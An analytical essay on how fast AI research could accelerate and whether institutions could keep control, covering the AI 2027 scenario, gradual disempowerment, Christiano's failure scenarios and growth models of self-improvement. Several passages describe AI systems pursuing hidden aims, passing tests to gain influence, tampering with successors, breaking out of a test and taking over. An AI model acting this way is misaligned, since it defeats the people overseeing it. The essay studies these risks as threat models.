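| Date in the scenario | Newest system | Multiplier | Progress during nine months of rule-making |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1, which helps with coding | 1.5 | About 1 year |
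| January 2027 | Agent-2, nearly as good as top research engineers | 3 | Just over 2 years |
| March 2027 | Agent-3, better than the best human coders | 4 | 3 years |
| September 2027 | Agent-4, better than any human AI researcher | 50 | About 37 years |

In the AI 2027 scenario, research speeds up by less than the workforce grows. In March 2027, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, equal to 50,000 of the best human coders working at thirty times normal speed, but this speeds up its algorithmic progress only fourfold. By then the company is limited by computing power for experiments and by its judgement about which experiments to run, rather than by coding. The speedup reaches fiftyfold when Agent-4 supplies better judgement as well.

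In the scenario Scott Alexander summarises in *Introducing AI 2027*, US officials recognise AI's importance in early 2027. A few dozen of them know what Agent-2 can do, but the public doesn't. By August the president and his advisers have seen an early version of Agent-3, but OpenBrain is about to finish Agent-4. The company's safety researchers then find signs that Agent-4 is pursuing aims of its own. The public first hears of the system in October, when somebody leaks the researchers' memo to the press. The government joins company leaders on a committee to oversee OpenBrain only after the leak.

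The officials' main problem is that their knowledge is out of date. An annual briefing on a technology that improves at its usual pace leaves them up to a year behind. If progress were 50 times faster, even a monthly briefing could leave them behind by more than four years of progress at the usual pace. They would also have to decide quickly, and most of the people qualified to advise them would work for the company.

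*AI 2027* has two endings. In one, the committee lets OpenBrain continue, and AI eventually kills humanity. In the other, the committee slows the work down and brings in outside experts, who help make the systems safe, though a small group of people ends up with enormous power. Both endings follow from the same research speed-up, so even in the scenario, the speed-up doesn't determine whether people keep control.

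A detailed scenario is less likely than a vaguer version of it, because each added detail could turn out wrong. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible given its level of detail. In a footnote, Kokotajlo and Lifland say that it shows roughly their mode, or single most likely course of events, and that their median dates for general AI were somewhat later. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI forecasts, called the scenario "a work of fiction". The story shows how the steps could fit together, but each step needs evidence from elsewhere.

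### How the authors have graded and revised it

When Kokotajlo and Lifland graded the scenario's predictions for 2025, they estimated that measurable progress was about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo had already written that things seemed to be going somewhat slower than the scenario. It also quotes Malcolm Murray, an AI risk specialist, as saying that people were starting to appreciate the "enormous inertia" of the real world.

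The team had published a new model in December 2025. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), they moved the full automation of coding back by three to five years compared with their earlier model. They explained this in significant part by lower expectations of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. The model's central dates were May 2031 for an automated coder and July 2034 for superintelligence, according to the Japanese technology editor 一色, in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*

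News coverage focused on the later timelines, but the implied takeoff also became slower, which matters more for governance. In the scenario, OpenBrain goes from a superhuman coder to superintelligence in less than a year. The new central dates put more than three years between those milestones, although this is only a rough estimate because the model produces a wide range of outcomes. Three years would still be short for a legislature, but it might be enough to pass a law and amend it once.

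The forecasts then shifted toward earlier dates. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo brought forward his personal median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. This milestone is reached when the leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In the next update, AI Futures Project reported slightly shorter timelines and a little more confidence in its methods.

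The latest revision, which is much larger, followed an estimate by METR that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, quotes the team as saying that, if METR is right, the acceleration caused by AI is five months ahead of the original scenario. All the forecasters on the team now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Lifland's median had been around 2030. They put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35 and 65 per cent.

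Kokotajlo had given such an acceleration only about a 4 per cent chance, so the new forecast partly corrects a model that had just failed. It also relies heavily on one estimate from one company, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Thezvi, who worries about AI as much as the forecasters do, still thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is less likely than not.

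Within about a year, the same forecasters moved their dates back by several years and then forward by almost as many. A government that had planned around any one of these forecasts would soon have needed a new plan. This instability is no reason for optimism, because if the people who study the question most closely can't predict two years ahead, legislators can't count on a clear warning.

### A century in a decade

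*AI 2027* follows one company for a couple of years. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, which Forethought published in March 2025, Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse look at what might happen afterwards, when AI systems do research in every field. They ask readers to imagine that all the discoveries and upheavals between 1925 and 2025 had happened in ten years.

In this compressed history, scientists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. Astronauts reach the moon in 1929. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that with only 24 hours to decide, they would probably have chosen a quite different and much riskier course.

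MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that the acceleration would be asymmetric. Technology would speed up, but people would still need to sleep, learn and persuade one another, and elections would still come at fixed intervals. If everything sped up equally, including thought and conversation, the same events would just happen faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse also ask readers to imagine that technology had developed at its normal pace since 1925, but everyone had been awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. People would have had to make the same decisions with a tenth of the time to think about them.

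They take this seriously because of a difference in growth rates. The world's human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year. They estimate that the amount of research AI systems could do grows about 25-fold a year, because each year the systems become ten times cheaper to run and companies have two and a half times as much hardware to run them on. This makes little difference while AI contributes almost nothing. But if AI research effort caught up with human effort and kept growing at that rate, total effort would be about thirteen times as large a year later, an increase that would take about 65 years at 4 per cent growth.

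Thirteen times the effort would produce fewer than thirteen times as many discoveries, because researchers would duplicate one another's work and the easy discoveries would run out first. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect progress to be uneven. Mathematics and computer science could advance very quickly, while particle physics and drug development would still have to wait for slow or expensive experiments. They still think advanced AI would probably produce a century's worth of technological development in less than ten years. That depends on whether the 25-fold trend continues until AI matches human researchers, and whether more thinking can solve many of the important problems.

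MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that governments could leave some of the resulting problems to AI, but not all of them. If a superintelligent adviser is coming soon, it may be wasteful for people to spend years on questions that it could answer in an afternoon. But a new weapon might arrive before any AI system that is both wise enough to help and safe enough to trust. Some solutions also work only if people adopt them early. For example, rival countries might agree to share power while none of them knows who will win, but the winner would have much less reason to agree afterwards. And a slow institution can't make good use of fast advice unless somebody has reformed it beforehand.

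They therefore recommend starting now on several tasks. Governments could ensure that data centres and chip production are spread across democratic countries, so that no single group controls them. They could remove rules that needlessly prevent officials from using advanced AI. They could also start considering areas with almost no law today, such as the rights of digital beings and property claims in space. Some of this would be useful even if progress stayed slow, since officials would be better prepared, but property law for space would then probably look like a strange priority.

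### What Chan and colleagues doubt

Chan and colleagues think the available evidence, which they describe as preliminary and sometimes mixed, favours acceleration over diminishing returns once companies have fully automated AI research. On their estimates, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. But this calculation assumes that nothing else slows progress, and they list several things that might.

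AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If the necessary experiments grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that software alone can't produce an intelligence explosion. The authors say nobody yet knows whether experiments will grow this way. Some tasks may also stay hard to automate, and the authors have no good data on which ones. Training runs can take three months or more, and adding automated researchers won't shorten them unless those researchers find a more efficient method. The authors acknowledge that the productivity gains so far fall short of what an explosion would need, though newer systems are probably getting closer.

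Chan and colleagues are also unsure what an intelligence explosion would do to the world. AI might become superhuman at mathematics and hacking long before it was superhuman at everything, which would give society more time. Even a generally superhuman system would have to wait for experiments, supply chains and regulators. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar argument about invention and diffusion. Chan and colleagues still think the possibility of severe harm justifies preparing before the evidence is complete, while Narayanan and Kapoor would want to know how much harm the preparations might do if the explosion never came.

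Requiring companies to report how much of their research AI does would be a relatively small burden if progress turned out to be slow, and it would provide the evidence that both camps say they lack. A legal limit on how quickly capabilities may grow would be a much larger burden. The authors propose considering both, but their evidence supports the reporting requirement better than the limit.

### Speed and loss of control

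Fast progress is a reason to think that oversight may come too late, but not that AI systems will try to escape it. Even if every system did exactly what its developers wanted, an intelligence explosion could leave parliaments years behind and make one company or government far more powerful than all the others. Obedient systems might even make it easier to seize power, because a leader would no longer need the cooperation of soldiers and officials who might refuse. This is why MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that solving alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend, would not be enough.

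The argument for loss of control also requires that some systems pursue aims their developers didn't intend, and that those systems be capable enough to get around the people and safeguards that would stop them. The Hugging Face incident is some evidence for the first premise and for a limited version of the second. It happened without an intelligence explosion, so this evidence doesn't depend on fast takeoff. But agents that broke out of a test fall far short of a system that people can never shut down.

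Speed could still make loss of control more likely. As AI takes over more research, people have fewer chances to notice faults and may lose the expertise to recognise them. A misaligned system could also tamper with the development of its successor, and the fault might pass through several generations before anyone checked. Developers could use other AI systems to monitor for this, but Chan and colleagues call reliable oversight by AI an unsolved problem.

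Automated researchers could work on safety as well as capabilities. If both sped up equally, people might understand each new system about as well as they understand today's. But safety work may be harder to accelerate. An automated researcher can check within hours whether a change makes a model better at programming, but it has no equally quick test for whether a model would behave well in a situation that has never occurred. Ord says AI progress might outpace technical safety research, deliberation inside the company and society's ability to respond. The last two depend on how quickly people can think and agree.

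## The case that speed is not the deciding question

The speed of takeoff may not decide whether institutions stay in control. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on change being slow enough for institutions to adapt, and Chan and colleagues fear it will be too fast for that. But people might lose control over many years without any sudden jump in AI capability, and some preparations that governments could make now might work even in a takeoff that lasted months.

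### Losing control by degrees

Christiano, who proposed the test based on world output, described a slow route in *What failure looks like* (2019). He starts from the fact that some goals are easier to measure than others. A police force, for example, can count reported crimes much more easily than it can tell how much crime it prevents. Machine learning is good at achieving goals that people can measure over short periods, because a system can try an enormous number of strategies and keep the ones that raise the score. If a police force rewards an AI system for reducing complaints, the system might prevent crime, but it might also hide the force's failures or make it harder to complain.

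At first people would notice such problems and choose better measures. Christiano expects this to get harder as the systems grow more complicated, until people need AI to fix the problems too, and then need a way to measure whether the fixes worked. For a while people would really be getting richer, and experts would disagree about whether anything was wrong. Countries that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. There might never be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone badly wrong.

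The same slow process could end suddenly. Training favours systems that perform well, and a system that sought influence for its own sake would also perform well in order to get more responsibility. Tests of good behaviour might not catch it, since passing them would help it gain influence. There might be no dramatic failure until institutions relied on such systems so heavily that people couldn't recover if many failed at once. A war or a serious cyberattack might then set off the failures. Christiano adds that if people are good at fixing small failures, they might never see a medium-sized one that would persuade them to do more.

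By then it might be too late to go back. In a 2021 interview on the AXRP podcast, Christiano compared AI systems to 100 billion employees. Once people had delegated all their work to these systems, they would have no other way to get it done, and the systems could stop anyone who tried to reverse the change.

Christiano says that a fast takeoff makes these problems worse, and that in a fast enough one they would arise inside an AI laboratory instead of across society. But he is "scared even if we have several years". Several years is much less than the decades Narayanan and Kapoor expect, so his essay is a better argument against relying on a five-year takeoff than against relying on a fifty-year one.

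Christiano now seems more worried about a fast takeoff. Thezvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* quotes him as seeing a reasonable chance that AI systems will be much better than humans at almost everything within a year. He also doubts that governance is mature enough to notice when things start to go wrong. The forecast changes which danger he thinks is closer, but the argument about measurable goals doesn't depend on it.

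### How a government could stop needing its citizens

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could slowly lose control of their institutions even if no AI system sought influence and every system did what its owner asked. Institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions can't run without human workers. The need for workers is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

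In a national government, the process might go like this:

1. Companies replace workers with AI because it is cheaper, and their competitors have to follow. Wages, which have made up around 60 per cent of the American economy for over a century, shrink.
2. The government collects less tax from workers and more from the profits of AI. It has less to gain from good schools, because its revenue no longer depends on skilled workers.
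3. People without jobs live on government payments. The government used to depend on their money, and now they depend on the government's.
4. The police and the army automate. A ruler no longer has to worry that soldiers will refuse an order, and AI surveillance helps the police break up protests before they grow.
5. Politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass and how to write them. Elections continue, but few voters can follow what the government is doing.
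6. It now costs the government little to take away people's rights, and people have lost most of their means of objecting.

The best evidence for the early steps comes from rentier states, whose governments are funded mainly by income such as oil revenue. Kulveit and colleagues argue that these governments depend less on their citizens and so can act more independently of them. But Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive a change in where a government's money comes from. However, Norway still taxes its citizens heavily and needs them to staff its ministries and army, so it is only a partial test of the argument.

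Kulveit and colleagues think other institutions could easily make a government's drift worse instead of correcting it. Companies that profit from AI would use some of the profits to influence politicians and public opinion. If voters asked the state to share out the wealth, they would become more dependent on the state just as its reasons to listen to them were weakening. The economy could be growing quickly and crime falling, so many people would see nothing to correct. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking signs such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, but say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

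Gradual change could also wear down society's ability to cope with shocks. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as a build-up of less severe disruptions that weakens resilience until a critical event triggers a catastrophe. This is a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor, who rely on resilience to limit the damage from unforeseen dangers. A slow takeoff allows more time both for society to build resilience and for these disruptions to erode it.

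### Would people resist in time?

The obvious reply is that people would notice what was happening and fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that gradual scenarios treat society as passive, with plenty of feedback that makes the problem worse and almost none that slows it down. Workers have often resisted new technology. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines from 1830. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly to win rules on the use of AI. Jedlička thinks the people AI displaces may organise better than earlier workers did, because many are highly skilled professionals. He also expects countries to follow different paths, so people are unlikely to lose power in the same way everywhere. The European Union's tradition of protecting workers, for example, might soften the shock.

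This makes a smooth slide into powerlessness less likely, but it doesn't show that resistance would succeed. Jedlička himself says that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. The screenwriters could pressure the studios because the studios still needed people to write scripts. If AI could write them just as well, a strike would not threaten the studios.

Resistance therefore has to come while people's work still matters. Thezvi distinguishes the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome, from a visible takeover, when AI systems are clearly in charge. In a gradual takeoff, years might pass between the two, and much of the public might start to resist only during those years.

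Even when people notice a danger early, institutions may not act on it. Kulveit and colleagues mention the tobacco industry, which spent decades using its money to influence governments and public attitudes. In 1950 Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill published strong evidence in Britain that smoking causes lung cancer, and the US Surgeon General reached the same conclusion in 1964. Congress soon required warning labels but did little to regulate cigarettes themselves. The FDA, which Narayanan and Kapoor use as an example of sectoral governance, tried to regulate them in 1996. The Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that the agency lacked the power to do so, and Congress granted that power only in 2009. Institutions took those 59 years because a rich industry fought them and millions of its customers were addicted, not because cigarettes changed too fast for regulators to keep up.

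But they did eventually act. The share of American adults who smoke fell from over 40 per cent in the mid-1960s to under 15 per cent by 2020. Scientists, courts and voters remained independent enough of the tobacco companies to keep up the pressure. Smoking did enormous harm, but it never removed society's ability to respond. In gradual disempowerment, people would lose some of that ability with each year of delay.

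### Steady progress to the same place

The economics blogger Noah Smith doubts that it matters much whether AI progress explodes. Writing on Noahpinion in November 2026, he points out that within about three years AI went from failing at simple addition to solving problems that had defeated human mathematicians, and nobody counts this as an intelligence explosion. If progress continues at its present rate, he expects AI to become superhuman in most fields within a fairly small number of years. In September, introducing a sceptical guest post by the futurist Ramez Naam, *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, he predicted that "the AI of 2040 is going to look godlike" either way. This is one reason he thinks people debating whether to slow AI development are asking the wrong question.

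Smith also gives an economic reason why steady progress might be hard to tell apart from an explosion. Companies tend to adopt a technology once it becomes useful enough to pay for itself, and the resulting burst of productivity growth is rapid but brief. A translation agency gains little from software if someone has to check every sentence. Once the software is good enough that no one has to check it, the agency might switch most of its work to it within a year. The agency would see a sudden change even if the software had been improving at a constant rate.

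His own posts show how hard the label is to apply. In July 2026 he wrote on Noahpinion that not much had changed "since we entered the intelligence explosion", and people still lived basically the same lives. In November he treated an explosion as something that might never happen. The July post also weakens his case somewhat, because it shows that AI can be smarter than people in many ways without transforming the world. He also discusses METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, which makes it less clear that present progress is steady.

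Even if both paths lead to superhuman AI, they give institutions very different amounts of time. A legislature could pass a law, see how it works and replace it more than once if superhuman AI arrives in 2040, but might not finish a first draft if it arrives in 2027. Smith gives a good reason not to relax if the explosion doesn't happen, but he doesn't show that a thirteen-year delay would be worthless.

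A change can also take decades and still be unlike anything institutions have dealt with before. Oliviahelens makes this objection to Narayanan and Kapoor, who use the slow spread of electricity as a guide to AI. Slow adoption is evidence about the institutions adopting a technology, not about the technology itself, and it reveals little about what the world will look like in fifty years. Earlier technologies gave people better tools for carrying out their own ideas, while AI can increasingly do the thinking as well. If we always judged new technologies by the largest changes we had already seen, we could never predict a larger one.

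The argument that speed is not the deciding question is most persuasive when a technology replaces people inside the institutions that are supposed to respond to it. Factories took decades to adapt to electric motors, but ministries and courts could study electricity from the outside because motors could not be used to draft laws or decide who should receive a pension. With AI, they may have to regulate the technology while handing their own work over to it.

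### Preparing for a fast takeoff

Institutions can respond quickly if they have made the slow decisions beforehand. US stock exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes if share prices fall 7 per cent in a day. They introduced the first version of this rule after the crash of 1987, and the rule halted trading four times in March 2020. Regulators had already spent years arguing about what counted as an emergency, so they didn't have to decide during the crash. The measures that Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare for AI could have similar automatic triggers.

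A fast takeoff might be easier to control in one respect. The most advanced systems need so much computing power and electricity that they are hard to hide, which is why Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, thinks capable states could have a lot of influence over them. If the whole takeoff happened inside a few companies, inspectors would have only a few places to visit, whereas in a gradual takeoff they might have to watch AI systems throughout the economy.

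But preparation works best when people know what they are preparing for. The exchanges knew which number to watch after living through a crash, but nobody has lived through an intelligence explosion. Leicht argues in *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy* that policies written now for superintelligence will mostly fail to address what matters, because we know so little about the systems or the risks. He would rather improve governments' general ability to make good decisions, for instance by bringing people who understand AI into government and involving unions and political parties early in decisions about jobs.

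Some preparations need less foresight. Christiano worries that a lab might produce a very powerful system, hold it back for safety reasons and then have it stolen. Pausing would then be risky, because the thieves could carry on without the same precautions. Better security would make a pause more useful whatever the system could do. But security takes time to build, and a company that started only when the takeoff did would probably be too late.

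In principle, a fast takeoff is not enough by itself to make institutions fail, because they can prepare for it. But they have to prepare before the danger is obvious, when governments are least inclined to fund the work.

### The politics of a slower one

Leicht thinks the most dangerous period for AI policy will come after companies have widely deployed human-level AI but before anyone has built superintelligence. Politicians would then be willing to consider drastic measures, but they would be choosing them during several crises at once. Leicht expects this period to last years, and says his argument doesn't apply to a rapid intelligence explosion.

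Office workers in every region might lose their jobs, and angry voters might demand unsustainable welfare spending or a crackdown on AI. Countries without access to the best systems might see their economies collapse, or attack a rival before it became too strong. Leicht cites Germany in 1914 as an example of how fear of a rival's progress can fuel a war. Officials would meanwhile receive so many warnings about different problems that they would struggle to pick out the important ones. Under this pressure, a government might hastily nationalise its AI companies and leave a few people with lasting control over superintelligence.

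Trouble might start before superintelligent AI arrives. Jedlička compares expectations about AI to a bank run, in which customers who wrongly believe that a bank will fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. He uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden break in society caused by people's expectation of superintelligent AI. On this view, a slow takeoff might leave years for fear and conflict to build up.

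Cotton-Barratt and Ord hoped that a slow takeoff would lead far more people to work on AI safety. Leicht agrees that many more people would pay attention, but doubts that they would make good decisions. Both could be right, since the same crisis can lead to good research and bad laws.

Leicht's argument probably applies best to takeoffs of intermediate speed. If human-level AI spread over forty years, job losses in any one year would be smaller and governments could adjust gradually. If superintelligence arrived within weeks of human-level AI, unemployment wouldn't have time to reshape politics first. A transition of perhaps five years could disrupt politics without giving it time to settle. If so, slightly slowing a very fast takeoff wouldn't necessarily make politicians' choices wiser, although it would give safety researchers more time.

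### How many attempts institutions get

Speed does decide how many times institutions can try something, see it fail and try again. Suppose each attempt to fix a problem has a chance $p$ of working, independently of the others. The chance that $n$ attempts all fail is then

$$(1-p)^n.$$

Suppose also that each attempt takes nine months and has a 30 per cent chance of working (a figure chosen only for illustration). In ten years a government could make 13 attempts, and the chance that they all failed would be about 1 per cent. In three years it could make four, with a 24 per cent chance that they all failed. If it had time for only one attempt, the chance of failure would be 70 per cent.

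Preparation raises the chance that an early attempt works. A government prepared well enough to have an 80 per cent chance of success on its first attempt would fail 20 per cent of the time, slightly less often than an unprepared government with four attempts. Gradual disempowerment lowers the chance that later attempts work, because each starts from a weaker position than the last. If the chance of success began at 30 per cent and halved after every failure, a government would have about a 50 per cent chance of ever succeeding, even with unlimited attempts.

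The calculation assumes that society survives each failure well enough to try again. Governments could be slow to act on tobacco because, although many people died during each year of delay, they could still act the next year. If an early mistake with AI led to a pandemic, or to an army that no longer obeyed anyone, there might be no later attempts, even if AI had been improving slowly.

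## How AI research automation could speed itself up, or fail to

The number of attempts institutions get depends partly on whether AI research can speed itself up. Noah Smith writes on Noahpinion that the central question in the debate is whether AI gets better at finding ideas faster than ideas get harder to find.

In their report for Forethought, Eth and Davidson illustrate this with automated researchers that each write one paper a month. A company starts with one researcher, and two papers double the efficiency of its software, so it can then run two researchers on the same chips. If the next doubling takes three papers, they finish in a month and a half. If every later doubling also takes 50 per cent more papers than the one before, it takes three-quarters as long, and the infinite series of doublings takes eight months in total.

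Now suppose each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last. The company needs two papers, then six, then 18, and the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months. Ideas get harder to find in both versions. But the workforce doubles each time, so progress accelerates if each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the one before.

### The growth model

Economists have a standard way of writing this down, which Charles Jones published in 1995. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply it to AI. Let $A$ be the efficiency of AI software and $R$ the research effort that goes into improving it. The growth rate of $A$ is

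$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} = c\,R^{\lambda}A^{-\beta},$$

where $\dot{A}$ is the speed at which $A$ increases and $c$ is a constant.

The exponent $\lambda$ measures how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at once. If $\lambda$ were 1, ten times as many researchers would make progress ten times as fast. If it is 0.6, they make progress only about four times as fast, because they duplicate one another's work and wait for one another's results. The exponent $\beta$ measures how much harder it becomes to find new ideas as software improves. If $\beta$ is 0.5, the same researchers make progress half as fast once software is four times as efficient.

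While people do the research, $R$ grows when companies hire. Suppose instead that AI does all of it, on a fixed stock of chips. When $A$ doubles, a company can run twice as many equally good researchers, so $R$ grows in proportion to $A$. Putting $A$ in place of $R$ gives

$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} \propto A^{\lambda}A^{-\beta} = A^{\lambda-\beta}.$$

Everything now depends on whether $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$, or equivalently on the ratio $r = \lambda/\beta$:

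- If $r$ is above 1, the exponent is positive. The growth rate rises as software improves, and progress accelerates.
- If $r$ is exactly 1, the growth rate stays constant, which means steady exponential growth.
- If $r$ is below 1, the growth rate falls as software improves. Progress continues, but each doubling takes longer.

Each doubling of $A$ multiplies the growth rate by $2^{\lambda-\beta}$, so the next doubling takes $2^{\beta-\lambda}$ times as long. When $r$ is above 1, the doubling times shrink by a constant factor and have a finite sum. If the first takes $T$ months, the sum is

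$$\frac{T}{1-2^{\beta-\lambda}}.$$

The table shows the results for $\lambda = 0.6$ and a first doubling of three months. Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient.

| $\beta$ | $r$ | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling | First ten doublings together | All doublings together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2 | 81% | 2 weeks | 14 months | 16 months |
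| 0.5 | 1.2 | 93% | 1.6 months | 22 months | 45 months |
| 0.6 | 1 | 100% | 3 months | 30 months | No limit |
| 0.75 | 0.8 | 111% | 7.6 months | 50 months | No limit |

Early on, we would struggle to tell which row we were in. The second doubling takes 2.8 months if $\beta$ is 0.5 and 3.3 months if it is 0.75, so anyone measuring to the nearest month would get three in both cases. By the tenth doubling, the process with a $\beta$ of 0.5 is almost five times as fast as the other.

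An $r$ below 1 doesn't guarantee slow progress either. Eth and Davidson consider a case where $r$ is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. Software becomes about 30 times as capable in just under a year. They think this may be similar to the current pace of progress from software and hardware combined, but it would happen when AI systems could already do all AI research.

### Why the series has to end

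When $r$ is above 1, the equation gives infinite efficiency on a definite date, which is impossible on real hardware. Eth and Davidson point out that signals take time to travel through a chip, and that a fixed set of chips can run only a finite number of different programs, so one of them must be the best.

Practical limits probably lie much lower. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) try to estimate them by comparison with human learning. They estimate that a human brain does about $10^{24}$ operations while growing up, and assume that training the first fully automated AI researchers would take $10^{28}$. Software could then become 10,000 times as efficient before it matched the brain. It could probably become more efficient than the brain, since an expert in machine learning has spent much of her life studying other things. Davidson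 and Houlden put the total possible improvement at between six and 16 factors of ten, and admit that this involves a lot of guesswork.

They assume that $r$ falls steadily to zero as software approaches the limit. If it starts at 1.2, their median estimate, it reaches 1 a sixth of the way there. If the limit is ten orders of magnitude away, progress would accelerate until software was about 50 times as efficient, and then slow down. An intelligence explosion could end long before reaching any physical limit and still leave AI systems far more capable than when it began.

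The equation also treats improvement as continuous, although a company has to build a new system before that system can help with the next one. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord shows that growth can't become infinite on a finite date unless the time taken by each round of improvement falls rapidly towards zero. Suppose each round takes a month, and software efficiency doubles in the first round, quadruples in the second and grows eightfold in the third. Efficiency then grows faster than exponentially but is still finite on every date.

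Training runs are the most obvious reason that the loop takes time. If the first run takes two months and each later run is 10 per cent shorter than the last, the total never exceeds 20 months, however many runs there are. If each is 25 per cent shorter, the limit is eight months. But efficiency gains used to shorten a run can't also be used to improve the model. A company that makes training 30 times as efficient might use a factor of three to finish sooner, which leaves a factor of ten for building a better model. Eth and Davidson therefore expect training time to delay an explosion but not to prevent it. They cite an estimate by Davidson that training time would make the step from automated researchers to superhuman AI take between one and three times as long.

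### Work that stays at human speed

AI might do most of the research while people still choose which experiments are worth running. If a tenth of the work stays at human speed and AI does the rest $s$ times as fast, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{0.1 + 0.9/s}.$$

When $s$ is 10, the factor is about 5. When $s$ is 100, it is about 9, and even infinitely fast AI can't raise it above 10.

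Once the process is close to that ceiling, better AI adds almost nothing to research effort. In the growth model, $R$ stops rising while ideas keep getting harder to find. With $\beta = 0.5$, each doubling would then take about 41 per cent longer than the last. The company would get a burst of rapid progress and then a slowdown.

A tenfold burst could still be more than a regulator can handle, and the human share of the work might shrink. Eth and Davidson note that when AI can do 95 per cent of the tasks, a company can move all its researchers to the remaining 5 per cent, which then get 20 times as much human attention. The ceiling would stay at ten only if AI remained unable to do the last tenth of the work even as the systems improved.

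AI researchers can also get in one another's way. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that technology for coordinating parallel work has usually kept up because research inputs grew slowly enough. If automation suddenly supplied millions of researchers, coordinating them could become much more important. Eth and Davidson expect AI systems to coordinate better than people, because a system can make a plan and then copy itself, so each copy already knows the plan. If they are right, $\lambda$ would be higher for AI than for human researchers.

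### Can labour replace computing power?

Researchers have to test their ideas, and large experiments need a lot of chips. How much this limits them depends on whether extra thought can make up for missing experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$. Let $L$ be research labour and $E$ the computing power available for experiments, with both set to 1 at the start. If the two have equal weight and $\sigma$ is 0.5, the research effort they produce is

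$$R = \frac{2LE}{L+E}.$$

With nine times as much labour and the same chips, $R$ is 1.8. As labour grows without limit, $R$ approaches 2, so adding AI researchers without adding chips could at most double the research effort.

Davidson and Houlden imagine replacing each human researcher with 30 AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which gives a company 900 times as much labour. The table shows how this would change research effort for different values of $\sigma$, using the general version of the same formula.

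| $\sigma$ | Relation between labour and computing power | 900 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Useful only in fixed proportions | No increase | No increase |
| 0.5 | Poor substitutes | Just under 2 times the effort | 2 times |
| 1 | Fairly good substitutes | 30 times | No ceiling |
| 2 | Very good substitutes | About 240 times | No ceiling |

The ceiling also depends on the weight given to labour. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If labour's weight were a third and $\sigma$ were 0.5, unlimited labour could raise research effort by at most 50%.

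Davidson and Houlden assume that $\sigma$ is 1. After allowing for duplicated work, they calculate that the 900-fold increase would speed up software progress by a factor of about 15. They also collect estimates from surveys of researchers, and choose a range from 2 to 32 with a median of 8. If $\sigma$ were 0.5, even the bottom of that range would be slightly too high.

Even when $\sigma$ is 1, fixed hardware weakens the feedback. If labour and computing power matter equally, doubling labour alone raises research effort by only 41 per cent. This halves $r$, so in the example with $\lambda = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.5$, $r$ falls from 1.2 to 0.6 and progress slows down instead of accelerating.

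In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate $\sigma$ from how AI companies responded to changes in the relative prices of labour and computing power. Labour and computing power are strong substitutes in their baseline model, so more labour could sustain an acceleration. Their alternative model puts $\sigma$ close to zero, in which case more labour alone might achieve very little.

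The two models differ in what they count as an experiment. Suppose a company gets ten times as many chips and also trains models that need ten times as much computing power. It can run ten times as many experiments of the old size, but no more than before on its largest models. If small experiments are informative enough, AI researchers can run plenty of them, but if they need large ones, they have to wait for more chips.

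Some evidence suggests that small experiments can teach researchers a lot about larger models. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. Automated researchers might also waste fewer experiments, because they could check for bugs beforehand and stop each run once they had their answer. Eth and Davidson make these points but also give the main reason for doubt, which is that experiments on a model the size of GPT-3 might reveal little about how to improve a model several generations ahead of today's best.

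Past progress may also have depended on growing hardware in a way that experiments don't capture. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence from Gundlach and colleagues that new algorithms have helped large training runs more than small ones. In an extreme case, new algorithms would not help a company until it had a bigger computer to run them on. But researchers may have found algorithms suited to large computers because they knew large computers were coming. If the supply of chips stopped growing, they might look for and find algorithms suited to the computers they already had.

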